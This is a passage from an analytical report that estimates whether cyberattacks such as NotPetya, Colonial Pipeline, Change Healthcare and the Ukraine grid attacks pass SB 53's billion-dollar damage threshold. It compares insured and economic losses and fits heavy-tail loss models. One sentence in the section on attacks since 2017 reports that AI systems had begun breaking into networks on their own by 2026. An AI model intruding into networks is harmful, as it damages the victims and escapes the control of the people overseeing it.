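Lloyd's calls the scenario an extreme event that "is not likely to occur", but puts it within the one-in-200-year range of risks that insurers must be able to survive. The evidence in the appendix doesn't support a probability that precise. Its table of past outages lists a 2012 thunderstorm as cutting off 330,000 megawatts and 153 million customers in part of the region, but the whole region had a peak demand of 194,000 megawatts and a population of 93 million. The entries for other storms have similar errors. The researchers used these data to calculate that a one-in-200-year outage would cut off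 431,000 megawatts, more than twice the region's peak demand.

Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report on the insurance implications* also criticizes the scenario's engineering. It describes the scenario as essentially the 2003 blackout combined with Aurora, a physical gap in equipment protection that Idaho National Laboratory tested in 2007. Aurora is not malware, so if the scenario depends on it, the number of infected control rooms is a poor guide to how many generators an attacker could damage.

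### Blackouts in North America and Iberia

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began with power-line failures in Ohio cut off 61,800 megawatts of supply to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. If we assume for simplicity that power returned steadily over 30 hours, users went without about 930,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $9.3 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. A joint US-Canadian task force put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. The agreement between these figures is limited evidence for the method, because the consulting firm ICF used the same kind of multiplication to produce one of the higher estimates.

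Anderson Economic Group, another consulting firm, added up different kinds of loss and estimated the total at $6.4 billion. Lost and spoiled goods made up $380 million to $940 million of it, and the utilities' costs another $1 billion to $2 billion. The narrow total would exceed $1 billion only if enough of the utilities' costs were for repairs, so even the largest blackout in North American history might fail the narrow test. It could still have met SB 53's casualty test, since researchers later linked it to about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

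There was no sign that the blackout did lasting damage to confidence. US GDP grew at an annual rate of about 7 percent that quarter, the fastest in nearly two decades. But most people had power again within two days, so this is limited evidence about the effects of an outage lasting weeks.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, cut off roughly 30,000 megawatts of demand, and nearly everyone had power again within about 16 hours. If power returned at a steady rate, about 240,000 megawatt-hours went undelivered, a loss of $2.4 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The Spanish employers' federation CEOE put the cost at €1.6 billion (about $1.8 billion) in an early estimate, while the bank RBC gave a range of €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion ($2.6 billion to $5.1 billion). Investigators blamed a voltage surge that spread through the grid and found no evidence of a cyberattack.

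These two cases suggest that $10,000 per megawatt-hour is a reasonable first guess for a large blackout in a rich country, though the true value could be half or double that. They also show that an outage of less than a day can pass $1 billion under the broad reading if it covers a large enough area.

### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

Hackers have caused blackouts, but only small ones. On December 23, 2015, an attack on three Ukrainian distribution companies cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Ukrainian officials put the electricity not supplied at 73 megawatt-hours, worth $730,000 at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. That estimate may be too low, but even if every customer had lost 2 kilowatts for the full six hours, the total would have been 2,700 megawatt-hours, worth less than $100 million at the one-hour Texas value of about $35,700 per megawatt-hour.

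A second attack, on December 17, 2016, cut off about 200 megawatts in and around Kyiv for a little over an hour. That is about 250 megawatt-hours, or $2.5 million.

| Event | Megawatt-hours not supplied | Cost at $10,000 each | Published estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 73 | $0.7 million | – |
| Ukraine, 2016 | about 250 | $2.5 million | – |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | about 240,000 | $2.4 billion | $1.8–5.1 billion |
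| North America, 2003 | about 930,000 | $9.3 billion | $4–10 billion (US only) |
| "Business Blackout", base version | 9,850,000 | $98.5 billion | $60.9 billion (direct) |

American prosecutors later charged officers of the same Russian military intelligence unit over both power grid attacks and NotPetya. The grid attacks caused perhaps a few million dollars in losses, while NotPetya, malware that spread among ordinary office computers, caused billions.

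### Colonial Pipeline and stored fuel

The calculation for fuel is different because depots and filling stations hold stocks. Suppose a pipeline delivers 1 million barrels a day to a region with five days of fuel in storage, and each barrel of shortage costs users $250. A four-day shutdown causes almost no shortage. An eight-day shutdown leaves users 3 million barrels short, which costs them $750 million, and a ten-day shutdown leaves them 5 million short, which costs $1.25 billion. The loss passes $1 billion after nine days, but an estimate that ignored the stocks would put that point at four days.

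Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline from May 7 to May 12, 2021, after ransomware infected its business computers. The pipeline usually delivers 2.5 million barrels a day, so the shutdown delayed about 14 million barrels, worth around $1.2 billion at wholesale prices. That value doesn't measure the loss, because Colonial still had the fuel and delivered it later, much as hospitals eventually received most of the payments delayed by the Change Healthcare attack.

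The real costs included higher prices, long queues, canceled trips and more expensive transport by truck and ship. Panic buying emptied thousands of filling stations, including some in places where the pipeline's closure had not yet reduced supply. East Coast drivers use about 130 million gallons of gasoline a day. Even if they had all paid 20 cents more per gallon for two weeks, the extra cost would have been about $360 million, and much of that would have been a gain for fuel sellers.

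No total for the Colonial attack is generally accepted, but the damage was probably below $1 billion even under the broad reading. The narrow total was far lower. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, about half of which the US government recovered, and the attack did not damage the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, so its lost business is also hard to count under the middle reading.

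### Why the scenarios cost so much more than the attacks

The main difference is how long the harm lasts. In Ukraine, staff restored power within hours by operating equipment by hand, and Colonial could restart its pipeline because it was undamaged. The "Business Blackout" scenario lasts for weeks because the attack destroys or damages generators and operators hesitate to reconnect the others. Anyone forecasting a similar loss therefore has to explain what would prevent a quick recovery, and stolen passwords or infected office computers are not enough.

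Attacks on power plants are also hard to scale. Plants differ in their equipment and protection, so an attack that works at one may fail at the next. Even in the scenario, the attackers prepare for many months, and protective equipment stops them at 57 percent of the control rooms they infect. Such attacks require expertise in both hacking and power engineering, although AI might make that expertise less scarce.

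Attackers' motives also limit the damage. Criminals want a ransom and gain little from a regional blackout, while governments with the necessary skills have to consider retaliation. The imaginary attackers in Lloyd's appendix limit their targets partly to avoid "all out war" with the United States. Fear of starting a war might not restrain a country already at war with its target.

Lloyd's wanted a scenario severe enough to test insurers, so it chose an attack that succeeds at every stage. If an attack has five stages and a 30 percent chance of success at each, it succeeds about once in 400 attempts. The scenario estimates the cost of a success, while the historical record consists mostly of attempts that failed at some stage.

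Losses from attacks have been small so far, but two blackouts in Ukraine and one pipeline shutdown are too few to rule out a very large loss or to estimate how often an attack might cause weeks of disruption. The accidental blackouts of 2003 and 2025 are better evidence of what users lose when a grid fails, whatever the cause, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an attacker is to make it fail.

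## Why insured losses and economic losses disagree

Insurers put their losses from NotPetya at a little over $3 billion, about a third of the $10 billion usually given as its total cost. For the SolarWinds hack of 2020, published figures range from $90 million in insured losses to $100 billion in total losses. People who work with insurance data tend to think the headline totals are inflated. Others, including some companies that sell estimates of the full loss, say insurance claims leave out most of the harm. An estimator needs to know how each kind of figure is produced before comparing either with the billion-dollar threshold.

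### How Property Claim Services makes an estimate

Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk, estimates what a disaster will cost the whole insurance industry. Verisk's 2018 guide, *PCS Global Cyber*, describes how PCS makes these estimates for cyberattacks.

1. PCS designates a cyber catastrophe when it expects insured losses of at least $250 million. The losses must share a cause and affect more than one insurer and more than one policyholder. For an attack on a single company, the bar is $20 million.
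2. It asks insurers and reinsurers for their own losses so far, their projected final losses and their view of the industry total. It combines the answers with market shares and publishes a first estimate four weeks after the designation.
3. It repeats the survey every quarter.
4. It declares the estimate final once the figure has held steady for two quarters, no lawsuit or other open issue could change it much, and most of the insurers agree.

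Suppose surveyed insurers with 60 percent of the market project losses of $240 million, which scales up by market share to $400 million. That estimate is sound if losses are spread evenly, but one very large claim at an insurer outside the survey could make the true figure several times higher. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, from July 2019, attributes more than 80 percent of NotPetya's insured loss to two claims.

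PCS also raised its estimate of insured losses from NotPetya from $2.7 billion to $3 billion in 2018, according to Asia Insurance Review. A year later, FedEx's shareholders sued over the attack, and Verisk warned that claims on directors' liability insurance could add more than 30 percent to the insured loss. Such claims would not have added to the damage counted under SB 53, because the act excludes a fall in share value.

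In the first weeks after an attack, insured-loss figures usually come from models of what insurers will pay rather than from surveys. The PCS procedure is too slow to meet California's 15-day reporting deadline.

### Cyber losses under ordinary property policies

About 85 percent of NotPetya's insured loss fell on property policies rather than cyber insurance. Insurers call this "silent" or "non-affirmative" cover, meaning that a policy written for risks such as fire and flood also covers malware without explicitly including it. The label is imprecise here, because Merck's property policies expressly mentioned corrupted data.

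An estimate that covered only cyber policies would have put NotPetya's insured loss at about $450 million. Some estimates do cover only those policies, which matters when comparing them with others. CyberCube, a risk-modeling company, put the insured loss from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion, but only for the standalone cyber market. PCS reports losses under cyber policies and other policies separately and adds them up, as the trade publication Artemis noted when PCS designated that outage a catastrophe.

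The two big NotPetya claims are hard to reconcile with what companies disclosed. Together they came to more than $2.4 billion, while the six best-known victims reported combined losses of $2.27 billion. Verisk doesn't name the two companies, but Merck was presumably one. Even if Merck's property policies had paid their full $1.75 billion, the other claim would have been at least $650 million, and none of the other five victims disclosed a loss above $400 million. Either a victim lost much more than it told shareholders, or the insurers' projections included money they never paid.

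### What drops out between the two figures

Suppose destructive malware hits 1,000 firms and each loses $1.5 million in repairs and lost profit. Their customers lose another $500 million, so the economic loss is $2 billion. Only 400 of the firms have insurance.

| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Economic loss | 2,000 |
| Customers' losses, which no policy covers | –500 |
| Losses at the 600 uninsured firms | –900 |
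| Losses during waiting periods, $300,000 at each insured firm | –120 |
| Deductibles, $200,000 at each insured firm | –80 |
| Losses above policy limits, $500,000 at each of 100 firms | –50 |
| **Insured loss** | **350** |

The economic loss is 5.7 times the insured loss. If 800 of the firms had been insured on the same terms, and a quarter of them had again hit their limits, insurers would have paid $700 million and the ratio would have been 2.9, even though the malware and the damage were the same.

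Waiting periods work like deductibles measured in time. A policy pays for business interruption only after an outage has lasted a set number of hours, typically 4 to 12, according to Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024). Verisk attributes WannaCry's low insured loss, $50 million to $60 million, to these waiting periods. Many firms also fixed the CrowdStrike fault before their waiting periods ended.

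Policy limits matter most for the largest losses. According to Verisk, the retailers Target and Home Depot and the health insurer Anthem used up their cover well before anyone knew the full cost of their data breaches. A smaller firm can fail when its losses exceed its limit. KNP Logistics, a British haulier with a £1 million cyber policy, collapsed after a ransomware attack in 2023.

War exclusions can reduce the insured loss from a cyberattack without reducing the damage. After NotPetya, Mondelez and Merck each spent years disputing with insurers whether such an exclusion applied. Insurers could not have relied on these exclusions if the same malware had come from a criminal gang.

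Third-party losses are the most confusing item, because insurers use the term for sums a policyholder owes to others, such as damages in a lawsuit. Cyber policies often cover those sums but usually don't cover the losses of customers who never sue, which may have been the largest part of NotPetya's cost. An insured total can therefore leave out harm that counts under the broad reading and include legal costs that count under none of the three readings.

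### SolarWinds: $90 million or $100 billion

In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid malware in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update. The hackers were spying, and then broke into only a small share of those customers' networks. SolarWinds' chief executive put the number at about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies, according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*.

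The $90 million figure comes from Bitsight's *The Financial Impact of SolarWinds*, a joint analysis with the modeling firm Kovrr. It covers investigation and response at insured companies, with costs based mostly on claims from earlier incidents. It excludes the costs to federal agencies, which were among the main victims, because they typically don't buy insurance.

The $100 billion figure comes from a news story, CQ-Roll Call's *Cleaning up SolarWinds hack may cost as much as $100 billion* (2021), which gives no calculation. The closest thing to a method is a remark by Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, that the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars if each of the 18,000 customers had to pay for a full response.

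A total of $100 billion would mean an average loss of $5.6 million per customer. That is plausible for a large company with Russian spies in its network, but far too high for one that downloaded the update, checked its systems and found nothing. Applying the $5.6 million only to the roughly 112 organizations the hackers entered gives about $620 million. If the other customers spent an average of $25,000 each on checks, which is a guess, the total would be about $1.1 billion. That is 12 times the insured estimate, whereas $100 billion is 1,100 times it.

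Even then, most of the money would have gone to investigating what the spies had done. Only the money spent restoring systems would count under the narrow reading. The middle reading would add little, because almost nothing stopped working.

### No single multiplier

The economic totals below are the ones built or criticized earlier, apart from two newer figures for the CrowdStrike outage and the MOVEit breach.

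| Event | Insured loss | Economic loss | Economic loss divided by insured loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MOVEit, insurers' informal view | about $700 million | under $1 billion | under 1.4 |
| CrowdStrike, Cyence's economic estimate | $0.3–1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | 1.1–5.7 |
| Marks & Spencer | up to £100 million | about £300 million | 3 or more |
| NotPetya | over $3 billion | $10 billion | up to 3.3 |
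| CrowdStrike, Parametrix, Fortune 500 only | $0.54–1.08 billion | $5.4 billion | 5–10 |
| WannaCry | $50–60 million | $4 billion | 67–80 |
| SolarWinds | $90 million | up to $100 billion | up to 1,100 |
| JLR | reportedly none of its own | £1.9 billion | cannot be calculated |

If an attack caused $400 million in insured losses, the estimated economic loss would be below $570 million using MOVEit's ratio of economic to insured losses, $1.3 billion using NotPetya's, $2 billion to $4 billion using Parametrix's, and about $27 billion or more using WannaCry's. An estimator who knows only the insured loss would therefore put the attack above or below $1 billion depending on which ratio they chose.

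More accurate estimates of economic losses would narrow the spread but not eliminate it. Even if we replace the doubtful $4 billion estimate for WannaCry with the $1.2 billion implied by Maersk's cost per machine, economic losses are still 20 to 24 times insured losses.

Economic losses can't be estimated from insured losses in the case of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). Three people in the cyber insurance market said that the carmaker had failed to complete a policy before the attack and appeared to have no direct cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Jaguar Land Rover Cyberattack Shutdown to Hit 4 Weeks* (2025). JLR declined to comment. Some of its suppliers may have had policies that paid, but nobody has published a total. Marks & Spencer reportedly had £100 million of cover, while the Co-op had no cyber insurance, according to Ropes & Gray's *Insure or secure*.

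The Parametrix pair for CrowdStrike is the most consistent in the table because one company estimated both figures for the same set of firms. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent of the loss, because large companies have high deductibles and their policy limits are low relative to what an outage can cost. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion for the whole industry. Dividing Parametrix's economic loss by that estimate gives a ratio between 5.4 and 18, but the two figures don't cover the same companies.

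The ratio of economic to insured losses also changes over time. In Germany, the losses of insured firms rose by about 70 percent over four years while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250 percent, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025). Allianz, which sells insurance, takes this as a sign that insured firms have become more resilient. A multiplier that was correct at the start of the period would have been about half the correct value by the end.

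### What 69,683 claims record

For ordinary incidents, insurance claims are a good record of what victims lost. The broker Willis studied 5,500 claims from 95 countries and found that insurance adequately covered more than 95 percent of the average data-breach loss, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. But insurers paid only about $1 billion on all those claims combined, roughly equal to the damage from a single attack at SB 53's threshold.

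Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* has a much larger sample. CyberAcuView, an organization founded by large cyber insurers, supplied 69,683 American claims for incidents from January 2019 through October 2025. Insurers had recorded a loss on 38,181 of them.

| Type of claim | Half exceeded | Top 2.5 percent exceeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| All claims with a recorded loss | $83,000 | $5 million |
| Firms with revenue below $25 million | $38,000 | about $1 million |
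| Firms with revenue above $250 million | $283,000 | $22 million |
| Faults or malware in a supplier's software | $253,000 | $100 million |

Verizon's analysts added each deductible back to the insurer's loss, which removes one source of understatement. They couldn't add losses above a policy's limit, and they call the results "a potential floor". Only about 0.7 percent of claims reached the limit, so the missing losses hardly affect the medians. But they greatly affect the last row of the table, where the top figures are the most the policies would pay.

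Other choices raise the figures. The analysts excluded claims on which insurers paid and reserved nothing, typically because the loss was below the deductible, so the median for all reported incidents would be lower than $83,000. Even so, Pain and Romanosky (2026) put the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, 27 times Verizon's median of about $110,000 for 2024. A likely reason is that many small incidents are reported to insurers but never become public.

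The study's percentiles describe losses per policyholder, while SB 53's threshold applies to the total damage from an incident. If a faulty or malicious update led to 4,000 claims of $253,000 each, the study's median for supplier-software claims, the insured loss would be just over $1 billion, although no single claim would look unusual. Someone who read only the percentiles could therefore conclude that billion-dollar losses were almost impossible.

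### Cyberwrite's comparison of 26 incidents

Cyberwrite used Verizon's figures to argue that claims data understate losses from serious attacks (Hinton 2026, *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*). The company sells underwriting reports and loss models to insurers, and it recommends basing policy limits on the full economic loss, which its models estimate.

Cyberwrite looked at 26 incidents from 2013 to 2025, ten of them at large companies. All ten cost more than $22 million, the threshold for the top 2.5 percent of large-company claims. The least expensive of the ten, at the British pathology provider Synnovis, cost about $42 million. The Change Healthcare incident cost $3.1 billion, 140 times the threshold.

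The figure of 140 is Change Healthcare's total cost divided by $22 million, a cutoff calculated from other companies' claims. It isn't a ratio of economic to insured loss, because it would be the same whether Change Healthcare's insurers had paid everything or nothing. The $22 million cutoff is also only the lower bound of the top 2.5 percent of claims. According to the law firm MLT Aikins, another study of more than 10,000 claims, by the company NetDiligence, included some above $500 million.

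Cyberwrite deliberately chose severe cases and acknowledges that they don't show how often such losses happen. When it adjusted the benchmark for each company's revenue, the gap shrank or disappeared in some cases. Maersk's NotPetya loss roughly matched its adjusted benchmark, and the losses at Mondelez and the casino company MGM Resorts were below theirs.

At five of the ten large companies Cyberwrite examined, the actual loss exceeded its model's estimate of a one-in-100 loss. For Change Healthcare, that estimate was $231 million, less than a tenth of the actual cost. Some misses would be expected because Cyberwrite chose severe cases, and it says the model describes a typical firm of a given size and sector. Change Healthcare's loss was so large because much of American medicine depended on the company, a dependence that a model based on size and sector can't capture.

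### Johansmeyer's case for smaller losses

Tom Johansmeyer, who led PCS and now works in reinsurance, is the best-known advocate of the view that cyber catastrophes cost less than people fear. The events in his catalogue cost a total of about $356 billion in 2025 dollars over 27 years, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. The worst year in the catalogue, 2003, had losses of a little over $130 billion.

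Many of the underlying estimates came from security companies or websites with a reason to exaggerate, so the true total is probably lower, which supports Johansmeyer's argument. Comparing cyberattacks with natural disasters, he wrote that losses stay limited because technicians can often restore a computer quickly, whereas Hurricane Ida left tens of thousands of physical repair points that crews struggled to reach. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, published by the think tank CSIS, reaches a similar conclusion, citing 25 years without a catastrophic cyberattack.

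This is persuasive about whether economies can absorb such losses, but it has little bearing on a $1 billion threshold, which is tiny next to the losses from a bad hurricane season. Nearly all the events in Johansmeyer's own catalogue reached $1 billion in 2025 dollars. The catalogue also excludes large attacks on a single victim, and JLR doesn't appear in it.

His use of insured losses to correct estimates of economic losses is more doubtful. For CrowdStrike, he chose the $1.7 billion estimate from Cyence, the modeling firm behind the WannaCry estimates, over Parametrix's $5.4 billion. He did so largely because he thought economic losses had not far exceeded insured losses in other recent events, such as MOVEit, Change Healthcare and an outage at CDK, which supplies software to car dealers.

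The evidence from those examples is thin. His MOVEit figure rests on informal interviews with insurers, who all thought the economic loss was below $1 billion but had no particular insight into uninsured victims' losses. For Change Healthcare, he used $1.6 billion, the top of UnitedHealth's April 2024 forecast, but the company's cost that year was almost twice that, not counting hospitals' losses. Delta's $500 million net loss would be 29 percent of a $1.7 billion worldwide total for the CrowdStrike outage, which seems high for one airline.

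Parametrix may still have overestimated the losses, and Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reports that insurers found the financial impact negligible. But the impact on insurers depends on waiting periods, deductibles and limits as well as on the damage, so a small insured loss is weak evidence of a small economic loss unless most victims had insurance that would have paid out.

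### Which figure suits which reading

The narrow reading needs a breakdown of claims by type of loss, which neither headline figure provides. In Verizon's data, response and recovery made up about 29 percent of the losses, payments to criminals and theft about 25 percent, and business interruption about 22 percent. The rest was mainly liability or unclassified. With that mix, a $1 billion insured loss would include at most about $540 million that clearly counts under the narrow reading and about $760 million under the middle one. The mix would be different for an attack that only destroyed data, because there would be little or no ransom.

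The insured loss is most useful for the middle reading, because property and cyber policies pay mainly for the victims' own repairs and business interruption. An estimator should first subtract liability claims and precautionary shutdowns where nothing was damaged. The remainder is a minimum, and the estimator then adds deductibles, losses during waiting periods, losses above policy limits and the losses of uninsured victims. For NotPetya, the 85 percent of insured losses that fell on property policies was more than $2.5 billion. If insurers paid what they projected, the total under the middle reading was higher than the $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion supported by the six companies' disclosures.

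The broad reading of the damage threshold requires an estimate of total economic losses, because insurers seldom see the losses of customers and the public. The estimate needs a stated method and a list of whose losses it includes, so the $100 billion estimate for SolarWinds doesn't qualify.

An insured loss above $1 billion, after those subtractions, is enough to pass the threshold under the middle reading, but an insured loss below $1 billion doesn't show whether the threshold was passed under any reading. A reliable economic total below $1 billion means the threshold was not passed under any of the three readings, because neither of the other totals can be larger.

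In the example of the 1,000 firms, an estimator could start from the $350 million insured loss and use the insurers' records to add back $250 million for waiting periods, deductibles and limits, for a total of $600 million. The 600 firms without insurance lost another $900 million, which takes the total past the threshold, but a survey of insurers would miss those losses.

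## How often billion-dollar cyber losses occur without AI

From 2017 through 2025, one cyberattack clearly caused more than $1 billion in damage under the narrow reading, three did under the middle reading and four did under the broad reading. The baseline probability of such an attack in the coming year is therefore not near zero, even if attackers get no help from AI. But these are too few events to estimate a precise rate, so analysts who want one have to also draw on smaller losses or hypothetical attacks.

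### Attacks since 2017

The table lists nine attacks for which at least one estimate puts losses at about $1 billion or more. It excludes 2026 because victims are still adding up that year's losses and AI systems had begun to break into networks on their own. Nobody has shown that any of the nine attacks depended on AI.

| Attack | Date | Published figure | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
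| WannaCry | May 2017 | $4 billion | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | $10 billion | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Equifax | 2017 | Over $1 billion | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| SolarWinds | 2020 | Up to $100 billion | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| MOVEit | May 2023 | $9.9 billion | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Change Healthcare | February 2024 | $3.1 billion | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
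| CDK | June 2024 | About $1 billion | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Bybit | February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover | August 2025 | $2.55 billion | No | Unclear | Yes |

The only clear case under the narrow reading is the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. Stolen money counts at face value, so the loss doesn't depend on estimates of repairs or lost profit.

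The credit-reporting agency Equifax paid more than $1 billion in penalties after its data breach, according to the IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024), but penalties don't count under any of the readings. The CDK figure is an estimate of what car dealers lost when CDK, their software supplier, went down. Because the dealers were CDK's customers, most of their losses count only under the broad reading, and the estimate is too close to $1 billion to tell whether the losses exceeded it. The CrowdStrike outage isn't in the table because it was an accident.

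### From a count to an annual probability

The *exceedance rate* is the expected number of events per year above a given loss. Under the middle reading, there were three attacks in nine years, so the rate is 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33 a year. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−rate) = 1 − exp(−0.33), or 28 percent.

| Reading | Clear cases | With unclear cases | Annual probability | 95 percent interval |
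|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow | 1 | 3 | 11–28% | 0.3–62% |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 28–43% | 7–73% |
| Broad | 4 | 6 | 36–49% | 11–77% |

The intervals run from the low end for the clear cases to the high end for the larger count. With three attacks in nine years, the record doesn't rule out any rate between 0.07 and 0.97 a year. At the lowest rate, nine years would produce three or more attacks only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the highest, they would produce three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time.

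The estimated rate also depends on the starting year. Analysts tend to start in 2017 because of WannaCry and NotPetya, which inflates the rate. Starting in 2018 leaves two clear cases in eight years under the middle reading, or a 22 percent chance per year. Starting in 2009 leaves three in 17 years, or 16 percent, although a search of the earlier years might find uncatalogued single-victim losses.

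Three of the four clear cases under the broad reading date from 2024 and 2025. If the rate had been constant, the chance of at least three of the four falling in the last two years would be about 4 percent. The rate may be rising, but this is the kind of pattern people notice only after seeing the data.

A rate of 0.33 a year is a reasonable starting point for a forecast under the middle reading, provided the forecaster also tries 0.07 and 0.97. These rates are worldwide and concern only damage, so they don't show how many attacks would meet SB 53's other conditions.

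### What other catalogues count

Johansmeyer's catalogue of widespread cyber events suggests a higher rate. Of its 24 events, 22 caused losses of at least $1 billion in 2025 dollars. That is 0.79 a year from 1998 through 2025, or a 54 percent chance of at least one in any year. But 16 of the 22 date from 1998 to 2008, when email worms such as ILOVEYOU and MyDoom spread around the world. Since 2009 the catalogue has only five attacks of that size, plus the CrowdStrike accident. Five attacks in 17 years imply a 25 percent chance of at least one in any year.

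The early figures are also the weakest. Many come from mi2g, a security firm that published no method and that critics accused of exaggeration. For the 1998 Chernobyl virus, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer chose $1 billion, partly because it met the threshold, and he calls the choice close to guesswork. An event listed on this basis can't help anyone estimate how often losses exceed $1 billion.

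Johansmeyer (2026) explains in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* that he left attacks on a single victim off his list because they don't necessarily have the wide secondary effects he wants to study. SB 53 makes no such distinction, so an estimator has to add them back. The list may also be incomplete, since it has grown from 16 events to 21 and then to 24. Johansmeyer put total losses from the 21 events at $310.4 billion.

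Two other lists use different rules. Verisk counted a dozen events of at least $500 million, half the statutory threshold, in about 20 years, or 0.6 a year. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 extreme losses from 2015 through 2019 and found five of $1 billion or more. That is an average of one a year, or a 63 percent chance of at least one in any year. But Cyentia's losses include fines, and it put Merck's and FedEx's losses from NotPetya at more than $1 billion each. If both are among the five, those five losses came from at most four separate attacks.

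Even recent totals need checking. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts the combined cost of MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK and CrowdStrike at $810 billion, but the catalogue's own figures for the four add up to $5.3 billion.

### Why cyber losses have a heavy tail

Tail models use smaller losses, which a count of attacks above $1 billion leaves out, to estimate how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger.

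Cyber losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but still common enough to dominate the total. This is partly because the damage from an attack is the product of several factors that each vary widely. If an attack hits between 10 and 1,000 firms, stops them for between 1 and 20 days, and costs each firm between $10,000 and $1 million a day, the damage can be anything from $100,000 to $20 billion. Malware is also easy to copy, so an attacker who can break into one firm may be able to break into thousands that run the same software.

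To fit a tail, a statistician first picks a cutoff u, such as $100 million, and sets aside everything below it, because the many small losses would otherwise determine the shape of the curve. The usual curve for the rest is the generalized Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that a loss already above u is also above some larger figure x:

(1 + ξ(x − u) ÷ β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. Suppose two attacks a year pass $100 million and β is $100 million. If ξ is 1, a tenth of them pass $1 billion, which means 0.2 such attacks a year and an 18 percent chance of at least one in a given year. If ξ is 0.5, only 3.3 percent of them do, and the annual chance is 6 percent. The smaller losses might not show clearly which value of ξ is right.

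A power law is a simpler curve, in which the chance equals (x ÷ u)^(−α). The *tail exponent* α equals 1/ξ for very large losses, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Losses ten times as large are a tenth as frequent with an exponent of 1, and about a thirtieth as frequent with an exponent of 1.5.

If the tail exponent is 1 or below, the theoretical average loss is infinite. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, but their observed average would still jump with each new record loss, so the average loss from a catastrophic attack would be a meaningless figure.

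A standard way to estimate the exponent is to divide the number of losses by the sum of ln(x ÷ u), where x is each loss and u is the cutoff. The four clear cases under the broad reading have losses of $10 billion, $3.1 billion, $2.55 billion and $1.5 billion. With a cutoff of $1 billion, the sum is 4.78 and the exponent is 4 ÷ 4.78 = 0.84, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 1.8. Replacing the White House's $10 billion for NotPetya with the $3.4 billion supported by companies' own figures raises the exponent to 1.08. The average loss is finite only if the exponent is above 1, so whether the estimate implies a finite average depends on which of the disputed NotPetya totals is used.

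### What studies of the tail found

The best-known finding is from the International Monetary Fund, which wrote in its popular summary that the size of extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. That figure is a model estimate, and no particular company lost that amount.

In the underlying chapter, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues estimated how large the worst loss at any one firm in a country would be in a given year. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, which describes yearly maximums and has the same shape parameter ξ as the generalized Pareto. The technical annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), lists 6,949 losses in 13 countries. The researchers divided each country's largest loss each year by the average operating income of its firms to compare large economies with small ones.

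| Largest loss in a country in one year | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exceeded in half of years | $58 million | $141 million |
| Exceeded in one year out of ten | $536 million | $2.49 billion |

The baseline shape is 1.32, equivalent to an exponent of 0.76. This shape and the amounts in the table imply that the annual chance of a loss above $1 billion rose from about 6 percent in 2017 to 18 percent in 2021.

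Those percentages can't apply separately to each of the 13 countries, because two or three countries would then suffer a billion-dollar loss every year, far more than anyone has recorded. The IMF staff gave more weight to countries with the largest losses when combining them, so the result mostly describes places like the United States. The one-in-ten figure fluctuates a lot from year to year, and the model's shape parameter ranges from 0.88 to 2.12 across its six versions. The chapter's direct losses include fines, which SB 53 doesn't count.

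Cyentia's 2020 study allows a rough check. Just over a quarter of its 103 losses, or about 26, exceeded $100 million, and five reached $1 billion. Losses ten times as large were thus about a fifth as frequent, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. This check isn't independent, because Cyentia and the IMF both used Advisen, a commercial database.

Academic researchers have mostly measured breaches by records stolen rather than dollars lost. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that breach sizes follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that breach sizes fit a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster than any power law's. Costs don't rise in proportion to records, so neither result applies directly to dollar losses.

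| Data | Tail exponent |
|---|---:|
| Four clear cases under the broad reading | 0.84 (0.2–1.8) |
| Johansmeyer's 22 events of $1 billion or more | 0.51 |
| Cyentia, losses from $100 million to $1 billion | about 0.7 |
| IMF, baseline and range across versions | 0.76 (0.47–1.14) |
| Maillart and Sornette, stolen records | about 0.7 |

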